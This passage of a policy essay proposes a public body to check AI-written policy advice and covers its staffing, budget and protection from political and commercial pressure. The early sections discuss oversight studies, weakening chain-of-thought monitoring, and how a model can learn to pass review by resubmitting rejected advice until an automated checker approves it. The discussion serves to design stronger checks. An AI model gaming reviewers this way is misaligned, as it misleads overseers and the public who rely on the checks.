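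Rahman and colleagues tested debate in 2025 on claims closer to policy. People judged disputed factual claims about COVID-19 with either two AI systems arguing opposite sides or a single AI adviser. They were roughly 10 percentage points more accurate with the debate. That is a worthwhile gain, but the researchers could mark the judgments because experts already agreed on the answers.

Another 2025 study, by Engels and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They measured ability with Elo, the chess rating system, in which a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games out of eleven. They ran four games between overseers and the systems they oversaw, and used the results to model a chain of AI systems in which each oversees the next, slightly stronger one. With a total gap of 400 points, the estimated chance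 of successful oversight was 52% for debate, 14% for a game of hidden identities, 10% for finding a flaw planted in computer code, and 9% for a war game. The chances fell further as the stronger system improved.

These games reward the stronger system for beating its overseer, so overseeing it is harder than checking an adviser that is trying to be right. The games still show that results depend heavily on the task, and that a method that works in debates may fail elsewhere.

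It is also hard to measure how well an AI checker works. *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports a test in which the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of harmful cases, depending on how the researchers had generated them. A scoring body that tested its AI checker on errors planted by its own staff would learn how well the checker finds that sort of error, but might badly misjudge how well it finds the errors in real advice.

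The safest way to use an assistant is to give it tasks whose results people can confirm. It might search 400 claims for two numbers that contradict each other, or for a source that does not support the sentence citing it. Staff can check each reported fault in minutes, so the assistant's reliability matters much less. If it reports no faults, the body has learned little, especially if the assistant and the adviser run on the same model and so may miss the same errors.

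An assistant can also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. In the road charge case, this reasoning might show that the system picked a mileage figure because that figure gave a total of £24 billion, a fault that nobody could see in the finished advice.

This source of evidence is becoming less reliable. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described this lack of control as reassuring, because a model that can't control its written reasoning will struggle to hide anything in it. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicted that models would become harder to monitor this way as they get more intelligent. Better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and some kinds of training can give them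 more control over what they write.

The AI Security Institute reached a similar view by testing new models itself. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. A checking body should still read the reasoning and follow up anything suspicious, but it should give very little credit for reasoning that looks sound.

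### Advice written to pass the review

Any of these checks can lose its value once passing it becomes the goal. A developer might train a model on which of its past recommendations passed review, or a ministry might instruct it to write advice that the checking body will approve. Even if neither intends to deceive, the system then produces more of whatever passed before. Some of that will be better analysis, but some will be vaguer claims, sources the reviewers are known to like, and arguments that rest on points the body cannot test.

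Repeated attempts have a similar effect without any training. Suppose half of a system's recommendations are right, and a checker approves all of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 recommendations, the checker approves 50 right ones and 5 wrong ones, so 91% of approved recommendations are right. Now suppose the system can rewrite a rejected recommendation without changing its conclusion, and each new version has the same 10% chance of being approved.

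| Attempts allowed | Wrong recommendations that pass, out of 50 | Share of approved recommendations that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 91% |
| 2 | 9.5 | 84% |
| 20 | 44 | 53% |

With 20 attempts, approval is almost worthless as evidence that the advice is sound, even though the checker is as careful as before. Human reviewers would remember the earlier versions and grow suspicious, but an automated check would take them into account only if someone had designed it to. Checking AI advice therefore requires the limit on private trial runs that the Dutch manifesto costings suggest, and the ministry must not be able to get round it by testing drafts on a copy of the checker's model.

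The scoring body should publish its assumptions and standards so that others can tell whether it treats everyone alike. It can still keep secret which claims it will examine and vary some of its tests from case to case, much as tax authorities publish the tax rules but not whom they will audit. From time to time, it should have reviewers who took no part in the original check re-examine some approved recommendations. If they find many more errors than the original reviewers did, the system has probably learned to get flawed advice through the first check.

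### Will checking fall behind?

Some people expect verification to fall steadily further behind AI systems. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, charities and universities to assess how oversight is likely to change. In December the institute found that some of the foundations of oversight were already weakening. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that many monitoring techniques are new and that nobody understands their limits well. The table of sample sizes supports the same conclusion, since an adviser that is five times as accurate takes about five times as much work to check. A better adviser would also propose more policies that no country has tried, so the checker would have no record of their results to consult.

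The opposing view is that a checker can be less capable than the adviser, because it can check the parts it understands and refuse to approve the rest until the adviser makes them checkable. On this view, a more capable system should be better at explaining itself, so if it can't support a claim in terms a competent economist can follow, ministers can do without the claim. Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that advances in AI capabilities must not reduce scrutability. Governments could apply that principle when buying an adviser by preferring one that gives slightly worse advice in a form they can check.

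The two sides disagree mainly about the cost of refusing. Suppose good advice would gain the country £1 billion compared with doing nothing, and bad advice would lose it £3 billion. Following advice then benefits the country on average only if the advice is right more than 75% of the time. The approvals in the example above exceed that threshold with one or two attempts (91% and 84%) but fall below it with 20 (53%). If the body can't tell which case it is in, refusing is sensible because the country only misses a possible gain.

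Refusing works less well when doing nothing is also dangerous. In a pandemic or a banking crisis, ministers who wait for advice they can check may lose more than those who follow advice that is probably right. Competition between governments could also make refusal work less well, though more slowly, if those that trusted their AI advisers without checking did better for several years. A checking body normally has no veto, so ministers can ignore its refusal anyway.

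For most domestic policy, partial checks and the power to withhold approval are probably enough for now. A tax change can usually wait a few months, start in one region or be reversed, and its main claims concern costs and incomes that ordinary statistics can test. The argument is much weaker for decisions that are urgent, new and hard to reverse, which are also the ones where ministers would most want a very capable adviser.

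### When the body cannot tell

A body that checks a more capable system will often be unable to tell whether a claim is right, so it needs a rule for such cases in advance. When a recommendation depends on a claim the body could not test, the body should publish the verdict "cannot determine" for that claim and withhold approval from every conclusion that depends on it.

The verdict should never become a mild form of approval. Staff who can't find a fault in an impressive argument will be tempted to call it "plausible" or "broadly reasonable", and ministers will quote those words. The body should not upgrade the verdict because the system has a good record on other questions, unless those questions were of the same type. Nor should it call a claim wrong just because nobody on its staff could follow it.

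Each such verdict should give the reason, because the remedy depends on it. If the ministry withheld the logs, it can hand them over. If the staff lacked the expertise, the body can ask an outside specialist. If the evidence does not exist yet, a trial may produce it, and ministers can decide whether to wait.

A cautious scoring body may be tempted to overuse the verdict "cannot determine", because events can never prove it wrong. The body should therefore publish how often it gives this verdict and ask outside experts to try to settle a few of those claims each year. If the experts can regularly settle in a week what the body could not, the body is giving up too early.

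For the road charge, the published finding might read: "The checker cannot determine whether the charge will reduce electric car sales by 100,000 or by several times that number, because Iceland replaced its fuel duties with a charge per kilometre only in January 2026, too recently to show the effect on sales. The recommendation depends on this figure, so the checker does not approve the conclusion that the charge is better than raising fuel duty. A two-year trial in one region would narrow the range."

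## Recruiting and keeping technical staff

To carry out the checks described so far, a checking body needs economists who know the policies and engineers who can run an AI system, read its logs and work out why it went wrong. Both can usually earn more in the private sector, and the engineers often far more.

### The size of existing bodies

Swagel (2026) reports in *The Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2027* that the CBO's 2026 budget is $74.75 million and that it had 274 staff in March. It published 779 estimates in 2025, not counting another 196 for the bills that fund departments each year. About 85% of its 2027 request is for pay and benefits, or roughly $233,000 for each full-time post, including $168,000 in salary.

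The OBR is much smaller, with 55 staff in March 2026 and an annual budget of £6.4 million. It spends about £100,000 on each full-time post, and its median salary is about £60,700. Government departments do most of its modelling. It buys personnel, finance and IT services from the Treasury, which costs a small office less than employing its own specialists.

Both offices find it hard to grow. In *The Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2026* (Swagel), the CBO asked for enough money to employ 285 people. Most of the new staff would work on subjects such as health care, border security and student loans. In autumn 2025, the office learned that intruders had gained access to some of its emails, and it now expects to spend more than $7.1 million on cybersecurity in 2026. Congress provided an extra $2.75 million towards this, but pay was also rising, so the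 office planned to leave six posts empty and shrink to about 268 people. It has asked for 285 again for 2027.

The OBR's budget is fixed in cash terms until 2027-28. Its staff costs rose by 5.9% in 2025-26, partly because it employed more people. If staff costs kept rising at that rate and other costs stayed the same, the OBR would exceed its budget in the final year of that budget period.

### The CBO's growing queue

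Every quarter the CBO lists the estimates it has not finished. The first row of the table below comes from the CBO's list for the end of 2025, and the second from CBO (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *CBO's Backlog of Congressional Cost Estimates Surges 40% in Six Months* (2026) gives the figures for the next two quarters. The last column adds the growth in the backlog to the number of estimates published to show roughly how much new work arrived.

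| Quarter | Estimates published | Still waiting at the end | Approximate new work |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | 166 | 270 | |
| January to March 2026 | 263 | 282 | 275 |
| April to June 2026 | 248 | 353 | 319 |
| July to September 2026 | 314 | 395 | 356 |

The queue grew by 46% in nine months, even though the office published 825 estimates in that time, compared with 779 in all of 2025. At its latest pace, the office would need nearly four months to clear the queue if no more bills arrived.

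The cause is uncertain. Bureaucracy Times points out that the quarterly reports do not record how many requests came in or how complex they were. The last column is also approximate, because a bill can leave the queue without an estimate. But six empty posts are about 2% of the staff, and output rose, so a surge in bills is a more likely explanation than a fall in the office's capacity.

Waiting times for estimates vary widely. One bill on the security of the electricity grid got its estimate 13 days after a committee approved it, while a bill on lawsuits over stone slabs waited four months. A bill on carrying concealed guns was on the list in December 2025 and still there the following September. Swagel says the office almost always finishes an estimate before the full House or Senate votes, so the longest waits are probably for bills that nobody plans to put to a vote soon. A body that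 verifies AI policy advice would find it harder to decide what can wait, because ministers can often act on a recommendation without a public timetable.

### Competing with AI companies

Many of the people who understand AI best already work for the companies that sell it. Transformer names Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia as firms whose salaries and share packages Congress could not match. Shares are especially hard to match because a legislature can raise salaries, but a public body has no shares to offer.

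Britain's AI Security Institute is exempt from the usual civil service pay limits so that it can attract people with the skills to test advanced models, which few public bodies have. The exemption probably helped it recruit, though researchers may also have joined for the work itself.

The OBR shows that an office can keep skilled staff for several years without high pay. Its non-executive members acknowledge that it recruits excellent economists from a small pool, on salaries that cannot match the private sector's, and they consider strong morale essential. Its latest staff survey scores were above the civil service average in most areas. Staff turnover was 15.9% in 2025-26 (about eight people), down from 18.3% the year before. At that rate, the average employee stays for about six years, long enough to work on a dozen forecasts. AI engineers would probably leave sooner, because they have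 more tempting offers than most economists.

Smaller benefits can also help. CBO employees have lower priority than House staff at the House childcare centre, and usually cannot get places for their youngest children. Swagel therefore asked for permission to help with childcare costs, and was still asking a year later. When he first asked, he budgeted $250,000 for it, a third of 1% of the office's request.

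### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress used to have its own technical office, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 to explain new technologies and their likely effects. According to Transformer, the office produced some 750 reports in 23 years, at the request of committee leaders and with the approval of a bipartisan board of a dozen legislators. Its advice ranged from quick reactions to questions to detailed studies costing hundreds of thousands of dollars.

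Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, when Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the House, was leading a push for smaller government. Tudor and Warner (2019), in *The Congressional Futures Office*, argue that the office was an easy target because it served a handful of powerful committee chairs and had little to offer other members. About a quarter of its studies were for committees chaired by members of its own board. It was also slow, with a typical assessment taking 18 months by the early 1990s.

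Every attempt to restore the office's funding up to 2019 failed, with votes almost entirely along party lines. Rebuilding the office would also cost much more than keeping it would have. Its budget was $22 million when it closed, equivalent to $45 million today. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that a modern equivalent would cost closer to $100 million, more than the CBO's entire budget.

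The GAO took over part of the work. It started with a pilot in 2002 and set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019, which has grown from 49 staff to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, considers the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. Tudor and Warner quote a Senate aide who had asked the GAO for a study of facial recognition and expected staffing alone to take six to eight months. The aide was doing the research alone in the meantime. The aide made this complaint in the team's first year, when it was about half its present size.

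Germany kept its equivalent office, which published a parliamentary study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT appeared. The office could respond that quickly partly because it already had the staff.

### The proposal for a Congressional Futures Office

Tudor and Warner, whose proposal Harvard's Belfer Center published in June 2019, thought reviving the old office would be a mistake. They interviewed more than 40 people, most of them current or former congressional staff, academics and people from civil society, and concluded that Congress had plenty of information. In 2017 its research service alone answered requests with 11,100 reports and other products. But members and their aides lacked the time and skill to judge and use this material.

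The proposed office would sit inside Congress and help any member or aide, for example by quickly analysing the technical parts of a draft bill. A joint committee of both parties and both chambers would elect its director. The office would employ few subject experts and instead call on a worldwide network of outside specialists. Its proponents considered the GAO's approach of hiring experts permanently too expensive and too rigid for fields that change quickly.

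Tudor and Warner's point about rigidity applies strongly to a body that checks AI advice, because AI changes faster than almost any other field. But someone inside the body has to judge whether an outside expert is right. Tudor and Warner found that congressional aides rely on sources they trust because they lack the time and knowledge to test each claim. Another difficulty is that many of the best outside AI experts work for the companies whose systems the body would examine. A network of outside experts can therefore add to a permanent technical team but cannot replace one.

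Transformer explains that Congress could also expand the GAO's team, give committees more staff, or create a regulation office with people who understand cost-benefit analysis. The regulation office comes closest to a checking body, since its staff would examine the reasoning behind rules. The number of committee staff fell by 35% between 1985 and 2015, so hiring more would reverse a long decline. However, committee aides work for one party or the other, so they would find it hard to act as a neutral check.

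### Five ways to fill technical posts

Paying engineers on a separate scale is the most direct solution. The body would need only a few, so the total cost is manageable. Ten engineers who each cost £100,000 more than the OBR's average would add £1 million a year, although that is nearly a sixth of the OBR's budget. The main drawback is resentment. A salary of £160,000 would be higher than anyone's at the OBR except the Chair's, and economists doing equally difficult work for less than half as much might leave.

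Short fixed terms would suit engineers who want to spend time in public service without giving up their careers. These engineers would also bring recent knowledge of how companies build AI systems. Britain's technology department already runs fellowships that encourage people in industry to take year-long secondments in the public sector. But if a newcomer needs six months to learn the work, training would take up half of a one-year secondment, a quarter of a two-year term, and an eighth of a four-year term.

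People on short terms also think about their next job, which may be at a company they are examining. An engineer who hopes to join that company has a reason to accept a weak explanation or put off an awkward test. This would be hard to notice, because a careless check that finds no faults looks the same as a careful one. The body should not count on engineers being tougher to impress a future employer, though some might be. It could have a permanent member of staff sign every finding and a second engineer repeat some of the tests. Rules on conflicts of interest would also help, though strict limits on later employment would put off some good applicants.

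Externally funded fellowships cost the public almost nothing in salary. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Kosar told Transformer that such schemes are broadly good, especially if they persuade people to stay in government, but also asked why Congress relies on private money when it could hire these people itself. Critics say the fellowships too often have links to the technology industry.

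This criticism is more serious for a checking body than for a legislator's office. A member of Congress hears from many advisers and can ignore any of them, whereas a fellow who tests an AI system may determine the published verdict. Even if the fellow is scrupulous, a company that dislikes the verdict will blame the funder's influence. Outside fellows could still build software or train staff, as long as they do not work on individual cases.

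Contractors make sense when the body needs expertise in a subject only occasionally. Three days with a specialist in road pricing would cost far less than a permanent post. The CBO uses expert consultants on health care, farming and economic forecasting, and Swagel planned to use them more. The OBR spent nothing on consultants in 2025-26. But contractors take what they learn with them, and a body that relies on them for its central work may be unable to judge the quality of that work. The Dutch identity office had this problem after it outsourced its photograph algorithm.

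Several public bodies could also share one technical team. An audit office, a fiscal council and a regulatory reviewer might each be able to afford three engineers, who would have few colleagues to learn from and would find it hard to cover for each other. A shared team of nine could specialise. The OBR already shares a model of the economy with the Treasury, under an agreement on how to maintain it. However, all three bodies might need the team in the same week, and the team might put whichever body controls its budget first. A shared team could also repeat the same mistake in all three bodies' work.

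A new checking body would probably do best with a permanent core of economists, engineers hired for four-year terms on a special pay scale, and contractors for rare subjects. A body too small to employ half a dozen engineers would do better to share a team.

### A staffing plan for 60 people

The plan below is for a British body that follows this approach. The cost of each post includes pension contributions and payroll taxes. Economists cost about the same as the OBR's average employee, and the other figures are assumptions. £200,000 for an AI engineer is enough only if interesting work makes up for part of the gap with private pay.

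| Role | Posts | Cost per post | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director and two deputies | 3 | £200,000 | £0.60m |
| Economists and policy analysts | 22 | £100,000 | £2.20m |
| AI engineers and auditors | 12 | £200,000 | £2.40m |
| Statisticians and model builders | 8 | £120,000 | £0.96m |
| Research assistants | 6 | £70,000 | £0.42m |
| Lawyers | 3 | £120,000 | £0.36m |
| IT security staff | 3 | £120,000 | £0.36m |
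| Editors and press officers | 3 | £80,000 | £0.24m |
| All staff | 60 | | £7.54m |
| Computing and use of AI models | | | £1.50m |
| Outside specialists | | | £0.50m |
| Offices and shared services | | | £1.20m |
| Total | | | £10.74m |

The total is about 1.7 times the OBR's budget. In Washington, pay and benefits alone for 60 people would cost $14 million at the CBO's average per employee.

The research assistants would check references and calculations, and move to whichever subject is busiest, as the CBO's assistant analysts do. The security and editing posts are probably justified even in such a small body. Of the 11 completely new posts that Swagel requested for the CBO for 2027, three were for cybersecurity and IT and two for publishing and digital communications. The lawyers would negotiate access to ministries' data and to the companies' logs.

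If the body's 48 analysts, engineers, statisticians and assistants each work 200 days a year and spend a third of that time on training, maintaining models and answering private questions, they have 6,400 staff days left for cases. If a full examination takes 150 staff days and a quick check for serious flaws takes five, they could complete 20 full examinations and 680 quick checks a year, or about 13 quick checks a week.

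The engineers would run out of time first. If each full examination takes 60 of their 1,600 days, the 20 examinations use 1,200 and leave 400, which is just over half a day for each quick check. If four of the 12 engineering posts were empty and quick checks still took 400 days, the body would save £0.8 million in pay but could complete only 11 of the 20 full examinations.

Raising the cost of each engineer to £400,000 would add £2.4 million and bring the total to £13.1 million. A founder should try the lower rate first and consider the increase if the posts stay empty.

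The body would have to recruit every year. With four-year terms, an average of three engineers would leave each year, even if none left early. If the other staff left at the OBR's rate, about eight more would leave, so the body would have to hire about 11 people a year just to stay at 60. The CBO, which is more than four times as large, wanted to add only 15 people in 2026, though money limited its plans. A new body should therefore expect to take several years to fill its posts, and should start with one or two policy areas that its first staff know well.

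## Protecting the body from political and commercial pressure

Even a well-staffed checking body can come under pressure when it publishes findings that ministers or companies dislike. Governments seldom abolish such a body, but they can weaken it if they appoint a loyal head, leave the post empty, cut the budget, hold back data, or announce a policy before anyone has checked it. An AI company can withhold models and records that the body may need.

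### What the law can guard against

The CBO and the OBR each have six main legal protections, which differ in strength.

| Protection | What it guards against | CBO | OBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | A loyalist in charge | Leaders of the House and Senate choose the director, on the Budget Committees' advice | The Chancellor chooses the chair, and the Treasury Committee of MPs must consent |
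| Fixed term | Quiet replacement after an unwelcome finding | Four years, renewable | Five years, renewable once |
| Removal | Dismissal for an unwelcome finding | Either chamber can remove the director by resolution, for any reason | The Chancellor needs listed grounds and the committee's consent |
| Budget | Punishment through funding | Congress sets it every year | The Treasury sets it |
| Information | Withheld data | A legal power to obtain agencies' data, though in practice the office negotiates agreements | A legal right to all government information it reasonably needs, and to explanations |
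| Publication | Suppressed or edited findings | The office publishes its own estimates | The office must publish two forecasts a year and decides what they say |

A single chamber of Congress can quickly dismiss the CBO's director. The OBR is more vulnerable through its budget, which comes from the Treasury, the department whose figures it examines. At the first hearing of the Treasury Committee's *The OBR* (2026), the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, asked what would happen if a "mad, bad or dangerous" government slashed the OBR's budget. Richard Hughes, who chaired the OBR until December 2025, said his successor could complain to the committee but the Treasury would still decide.

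Hughes's predecessor, Robert Chote, never had to complain. He thought the Treasury had little reason to cut the OBR's funding, because a weaker OBR would make the Treasury's own work harder. The Treasury needs the OBR's forecast for every Budget. A body that checked AI advice would lack this protection, since a ministry could cut the funding of such a critic without losing anything it needs. The National Audit Office is a better model, because a commission of MPs sets its budget and the Treasury has to pay it.

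A clause in a statute is also not enough to protect a checking body's freedom to publish. The government may ask the Office for Budget Responsibility to correct facts in a draft. Civil Service World's *Treasury criticised by MPs* reports a committee of MPs' conclusion that in 2014 Danny Alexander, then a Treasury minister, asked for changes that were not factual. A checking body should publish every change that a ministry or company requests and say whether it accepted the change.

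### Attacks on the CBO

The White House and Republican leaders started criticising the CBO before it published its estimate of the House tax bill on 4 June 2025 (Mascaro, 2025, *The Budget Office says Trump’s spending bill would add $2.4 trillion*). Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, called the office "historically wrong" and suggested that its staff were biased. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said it had been "flat wrong" about the 2017 tax cuts.

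Thune's complaint has some basis. Revenue was $1.5 trillion, or 5.6%, higher than the CBO had predicted. The office attributed much of the gap to the burst of inflation in 2021, which raised tax receipts independently of the tax cuts. In an article excerpted on the blog Econbrowser, Philip Joyce, the historian of the CBO, goes further than the CBO and attributes the whole gap to inflation.

The charge of bias rested on donations that some employees had made to Democratic candidates or left-leaning groups over 25 years. Joyce replied that the Washington Post's fact-checker had debunked the significance of those donations, that the law requires the office to hire "without regard to political affiliation", and that its procedures include checks against bias. None of this rules out bias in a particular estimate. But a biased office would make errors that favoured one party, and anyone can check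 its published record for that pattern, which would be much stronger evidence than a list of donors.

Joyce was more worried about where the attacks came from. Supporters of a bill have always complained when the CBO's figures hurt it, and in the past the Budget Committees generally defended the office against the executive. In 2025 more of the critics were in Congress, and the committees gave it little support. This matters because Congress, unlike the President, can dismiss the CBO's director.

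On 15 January 2026 Cory Mills, a Florida Republican, proposed a House resolution to remove Phillip Swagel as director of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). The resolution, *Removing the Director of the Congressional Budget Office* (2026), would take effect on the day the House adopted it. Either chamber can remove the director alone, according to The Lobby News' *Removing the Director of the Congressional Budget Office*. On the same day another bill proposed renaming the CBO the "China Budget Office", according to GovInfo's index of congressional business, *Congressional Budget Office*. Mills's resolution went to the House Budget Committee, and the tracking site BillTrack50 showed no further action by June.

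The law would have allowed the removal, but the resolution stalled because too few members pursued it. A body that verifies AI policy advice should have stronger protection, such as a rule that both chambers must agree to a removal and give a reason like misconduct or incapacity. Even then, legislators could wait for a term to end. Swagel's four-year term began in 2023, so Congress will soon be able to replace him without removing him.

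### A 15-year term for a White House official

A long term protects whoever gets the job, so it raises the stakes of the appointment. The head of the GAO serves for 15 years. *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO* (Krawzak, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a senior official in the White House budget office. The GAO had repeatedly accused the administration of illegally withholding money that Congress had approved. In September it found that the President had broken the law by cancelling $810 million of spending. Russ Vought, the White House budget director and Ueland's superior, called the GAO "hyper partisan".

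By law, a commission of ten legislators recommends candidates to the president for head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee responsible, accused Republicans of skipping the commission's bipartisan deliberations on Trump's nominee, Ueland. *Trump's GAO pick was a done deal before Congress got a say* (Heckman, 2026) reports that a committee aide also said the nomination had bypassed the process. The committee approved Ueland anyway, and the full Senate was due to vote by the end of the year. *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee* (Heckman, 2026) reports that Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, had blocked plans to include Ueland in a single vote on many nominees.

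A nominee's past does not always predict how they will act in office. Swagel worked at the Treasury under a Republican president, and his office's estimates still angered Republicans. But Ueland would have to rule on spending decisions that his old office helped make. A stricter law would let the president choose only from the commission's list and would exclude anyone who had recently worked for an organisation that the body examines. For a body that checks AI advice, those organisations should include the companies that supply the advice.

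### The OBR after its leak

The OBR caused its own worst crisis. On 26 November 2025, outsiders obtained its forecast, including details of the Budget, before the Chancellor announced them. The forecast's web address followed the same pattern as those of earlier reports. According to the BBC (2025), people first guessed it correctly at 11:35 and did so 43 more times by 12:07. Investigators found two mistakes in how the OBR had set up its website, and no hostile cyber activity.

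The report on the leak came out on 1 December (OBR, *Investigation into November 2025 EFO publication error*, 2025). It concluded that the failure had "inflicted heavy damage on the OBR’s reputation" (quoted in PoliticsHome, *Budget leak worst error in OBR history says investigation*). Hughes resigned the same day (*Update on the Chair of the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR)*, 2025).

Hughes resigned when relations with the Treasury were already poor, though no minister had forced the error. Tetlow, in *A strong OBR is in everyone's interests*, describes a fractious relationship between Hughes and the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, and says the Treasury seemed to treat the OBR's forecasting process as "fair game" in its briefings before the Budget. Hughes had drafted a letter to correct press reports that the forecast had improved at the last minute and that the OBR had colluded with the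 Treasury over which weeks' interest rates to use. The OBR had chosen those weeks in the summer, before anyone could know whom they would help.

Tetlow feared that Reeves would pick a more compliant successor. The Treasury Committee could veto such a choice, but it could not make the Treasury nominate anyone. The Treasury began recruiting on 20 February 2026 and nominated the economist Jonathan Haskel on 23 June (Civil Service World, *Imperial College professor nominated by Reeves as next OBR chair*, 2026). The committee questioned Haskel on 15 July and published its consent the next day (Beyond the Vote, *Appointment of Professor Jonathan Haskel as Chair*, 2026). By then the OBR had gone seven and a half months without a permanent chair.

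The OBR's two remaining senior members produced the spring forecast. At the final hearing, titled *The OBR* (Treasury Committee, 2026) like the first, the Labour MP John Grady argued that the OBR was not properly constituted, because the 2011 Act says it consists of a chair and other members. A Treasury official replied that the Act lets the office continue during a vacancy. The official was probably right about a short gap, but a government could rely on the same provision to leave an awkward post empty for years.

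The Treasury Committee's report *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026) criticises the Treasury for taking more than six months to make a nomination, and warns that a future committee could ignore requests to hurry. This is a weak threat, since a slower committee would only lengthen the vacancy. It would be more effective to let the committee nominate a candidate itself if the Treasury missed a deadline of, say, four months.

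The leak also weakened the OBR's control over publication. The OBR's *Response to the November 2025 Economic and fiscal outlook publication error* (2026) describes interim arrangements that use the government's website as well as the OBR's. Hillier stressed that the Treasury would not interfere with the content. Even so, a new checking body should test its own secure publishing system before it takes its first case.

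Parliament defended the OBR more clearly than Congress had defended the CBO. In September 2026 the Treasury Committee rejected fundamental changes to the OBR's position or independence in *Don't shoot the messenger*. It asked for a ten-year forecast alongside the five-year one, which would not affect the fiscal rules, and for a parliamentary debate on the OBR's 50-year projections. The committee may support the OBR partly because it can veto appointments, which gives MPs some responsibility for the people they question.

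### Bypassing the checker or removing its staff

A government can bypass a scoring body without removing any of its protections by acting before it reports. In September 2022, Liz Truss's new government announced tax cuts worth more than 1% of GDP without a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility. The law did not require a forecast for each large announcement. Investors were alarmed, and the government soon reversed most of the cuts.

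A 2024 law, known as the fiscal lock, now requires an OBR assessment of measures on that scale. Hughes believes it would have led to a forecast in 2022, either before the announcement or soon afterwards. Chote supports the aim but doubts it is simple to carry out, because a forecast takes about eight weeks and needs staff from departments with other work to do. A lock for AI advice could take less time, since it would require only the quick check for serious flaws before ministers announced a large policy. If they announced the policy first, the body could still demand the logs and publish its findings.

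Hungary's parliament created a fiscal council in 2008, with its own analysts and a former IMF economist, György Kopits, as chair. The council criticised the plans of Viktor Orbán's new government in 2010. At the end of that year the governing majority cut almost all of the council's funding, and its analysts lost their jobs. The three-member council that replaced it has more formal power, since it can veto the budget, but relies mainly on other institutions for analysis.

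Hungary's legislature itself cut the analysts' funding, so having the legislature set their budget would not have protected them. This protection is weak in most parliamentary systems because the government controls the majority. Funding fixed for five years would be harder to cut if some opposition members had to approve any reduction, though Orbán's party held two-thirds of the seats in 2010 and could have changed that rule too.

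### Dependence on AI companies

Budget offices rarely face commercial pressure. The CBO, for example, does not rent its economic models from the sponsors of the bills it examines. A body that used AI models to search AI policy advice for errors might rent a model from the company whose advice it was checking, because that company could make the best model for the job.

The company that supplies the body's AI model could raise its price, limit the body's use or change the model without notice. The plan for a body of 60 people sets aside £1.5 million for computing and AI models. If the price doubled, the extra cost would equal that of 15 of the body's 22 economists. Staff who know that the contract is up for renewal may also soften a finding, even if the company never threatens them or asks them to.

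The body would also need the company's records and its engineers' help. Without a legal right to them, it would depend on the company's goodwill, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report.

Some of the body's own engineers may hope to work for the company next. Such moves are common elsewhere. Less than three months after resigning from the OBR, Hughes told MPs that he was a senior economic adviser at Taula Capital, an investment firm. Nothing suggests that this affected his forecasts. A clear rule on later jobs would protect honest staff from being suspected of helping a future employer.

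### The example of credit-rating agencies

Credit-rating agencies such as Moody's grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors originally paid for the grades, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies to grade securities built from thousands of home loans. A bank that expected a poor grade from one agency could take its business to another.

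The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that Moody's revenue from rating complex financial products had grown from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that it had given its top grade in 2006.

Payment was not the only cause. The agencies' models relied on data from decades when house prices had never fallen sharply across the whole United States, and an agency paid by investors could have made the same mistake. But former Moody's employees told the commission that managers had pressed them to protect market share. The economists Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia also found in 2016 that rating analysts tended to grade companies that later hired them more favourably than other agencies did.

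A publicly funded checking body would not charge AI companies for each verdict. However, discounted computing, early access to new models and engineers on loan are also worth money. The body should refuse them, or accept them only on terms the supplier offers to every customer.

### Reducing the dependence

Buying models from several suppliers limits the harm any one supplier can do. The body should not rely on a company's model to judge that company's adviser. It should also run at least one model with downloadable weights on its own computers, because no supplier can withdraw or alter that copy. Such a model may be weaker than the best ones, but it is good enough for tasks whose results staff can confirm. The main drawback is the added work, since engineers must test each extra model separately.

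The OBR's right to information covers only government information, so a similar right would not give the body access to a company's records. A law could make access a condition of selling AI advice to government, and could require companies to charge the body their normal prices. Contracts could impose the same terms sooner, but the body would also be checking the ministry that signs the contract, and that ministry might prefer weak terms.

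A cooling-off period would bar staff from working for a company they had examined until, for example, six months after they left the body. An unpaid ban would deter applicants, so the body should pay former staff while it lasts. If three engineers left each year and each cost £200,000 a year to employ, paying all three for six months would cost at most £300,000, or about 3% of the 60-person body's budget. A longer ban would protect the body better but cost more. Anyone who applies for a job at a company the body examines should also stop working on that company's cases at once.

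Public funding avoids the rating agencies' main conflict of interest. The money could come from general taxation or from a levy on every company that sells AI systems to government. In the United States, a levy, mostly on listed companies, funds the board that inspects company auditors, so an audit firm that dislikes an inspection cannot withdraw the board's funding. Suppliers could still lobby legislators for a lower levy, which is a reason to fix it for several years.

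### Who checks an insulated checker

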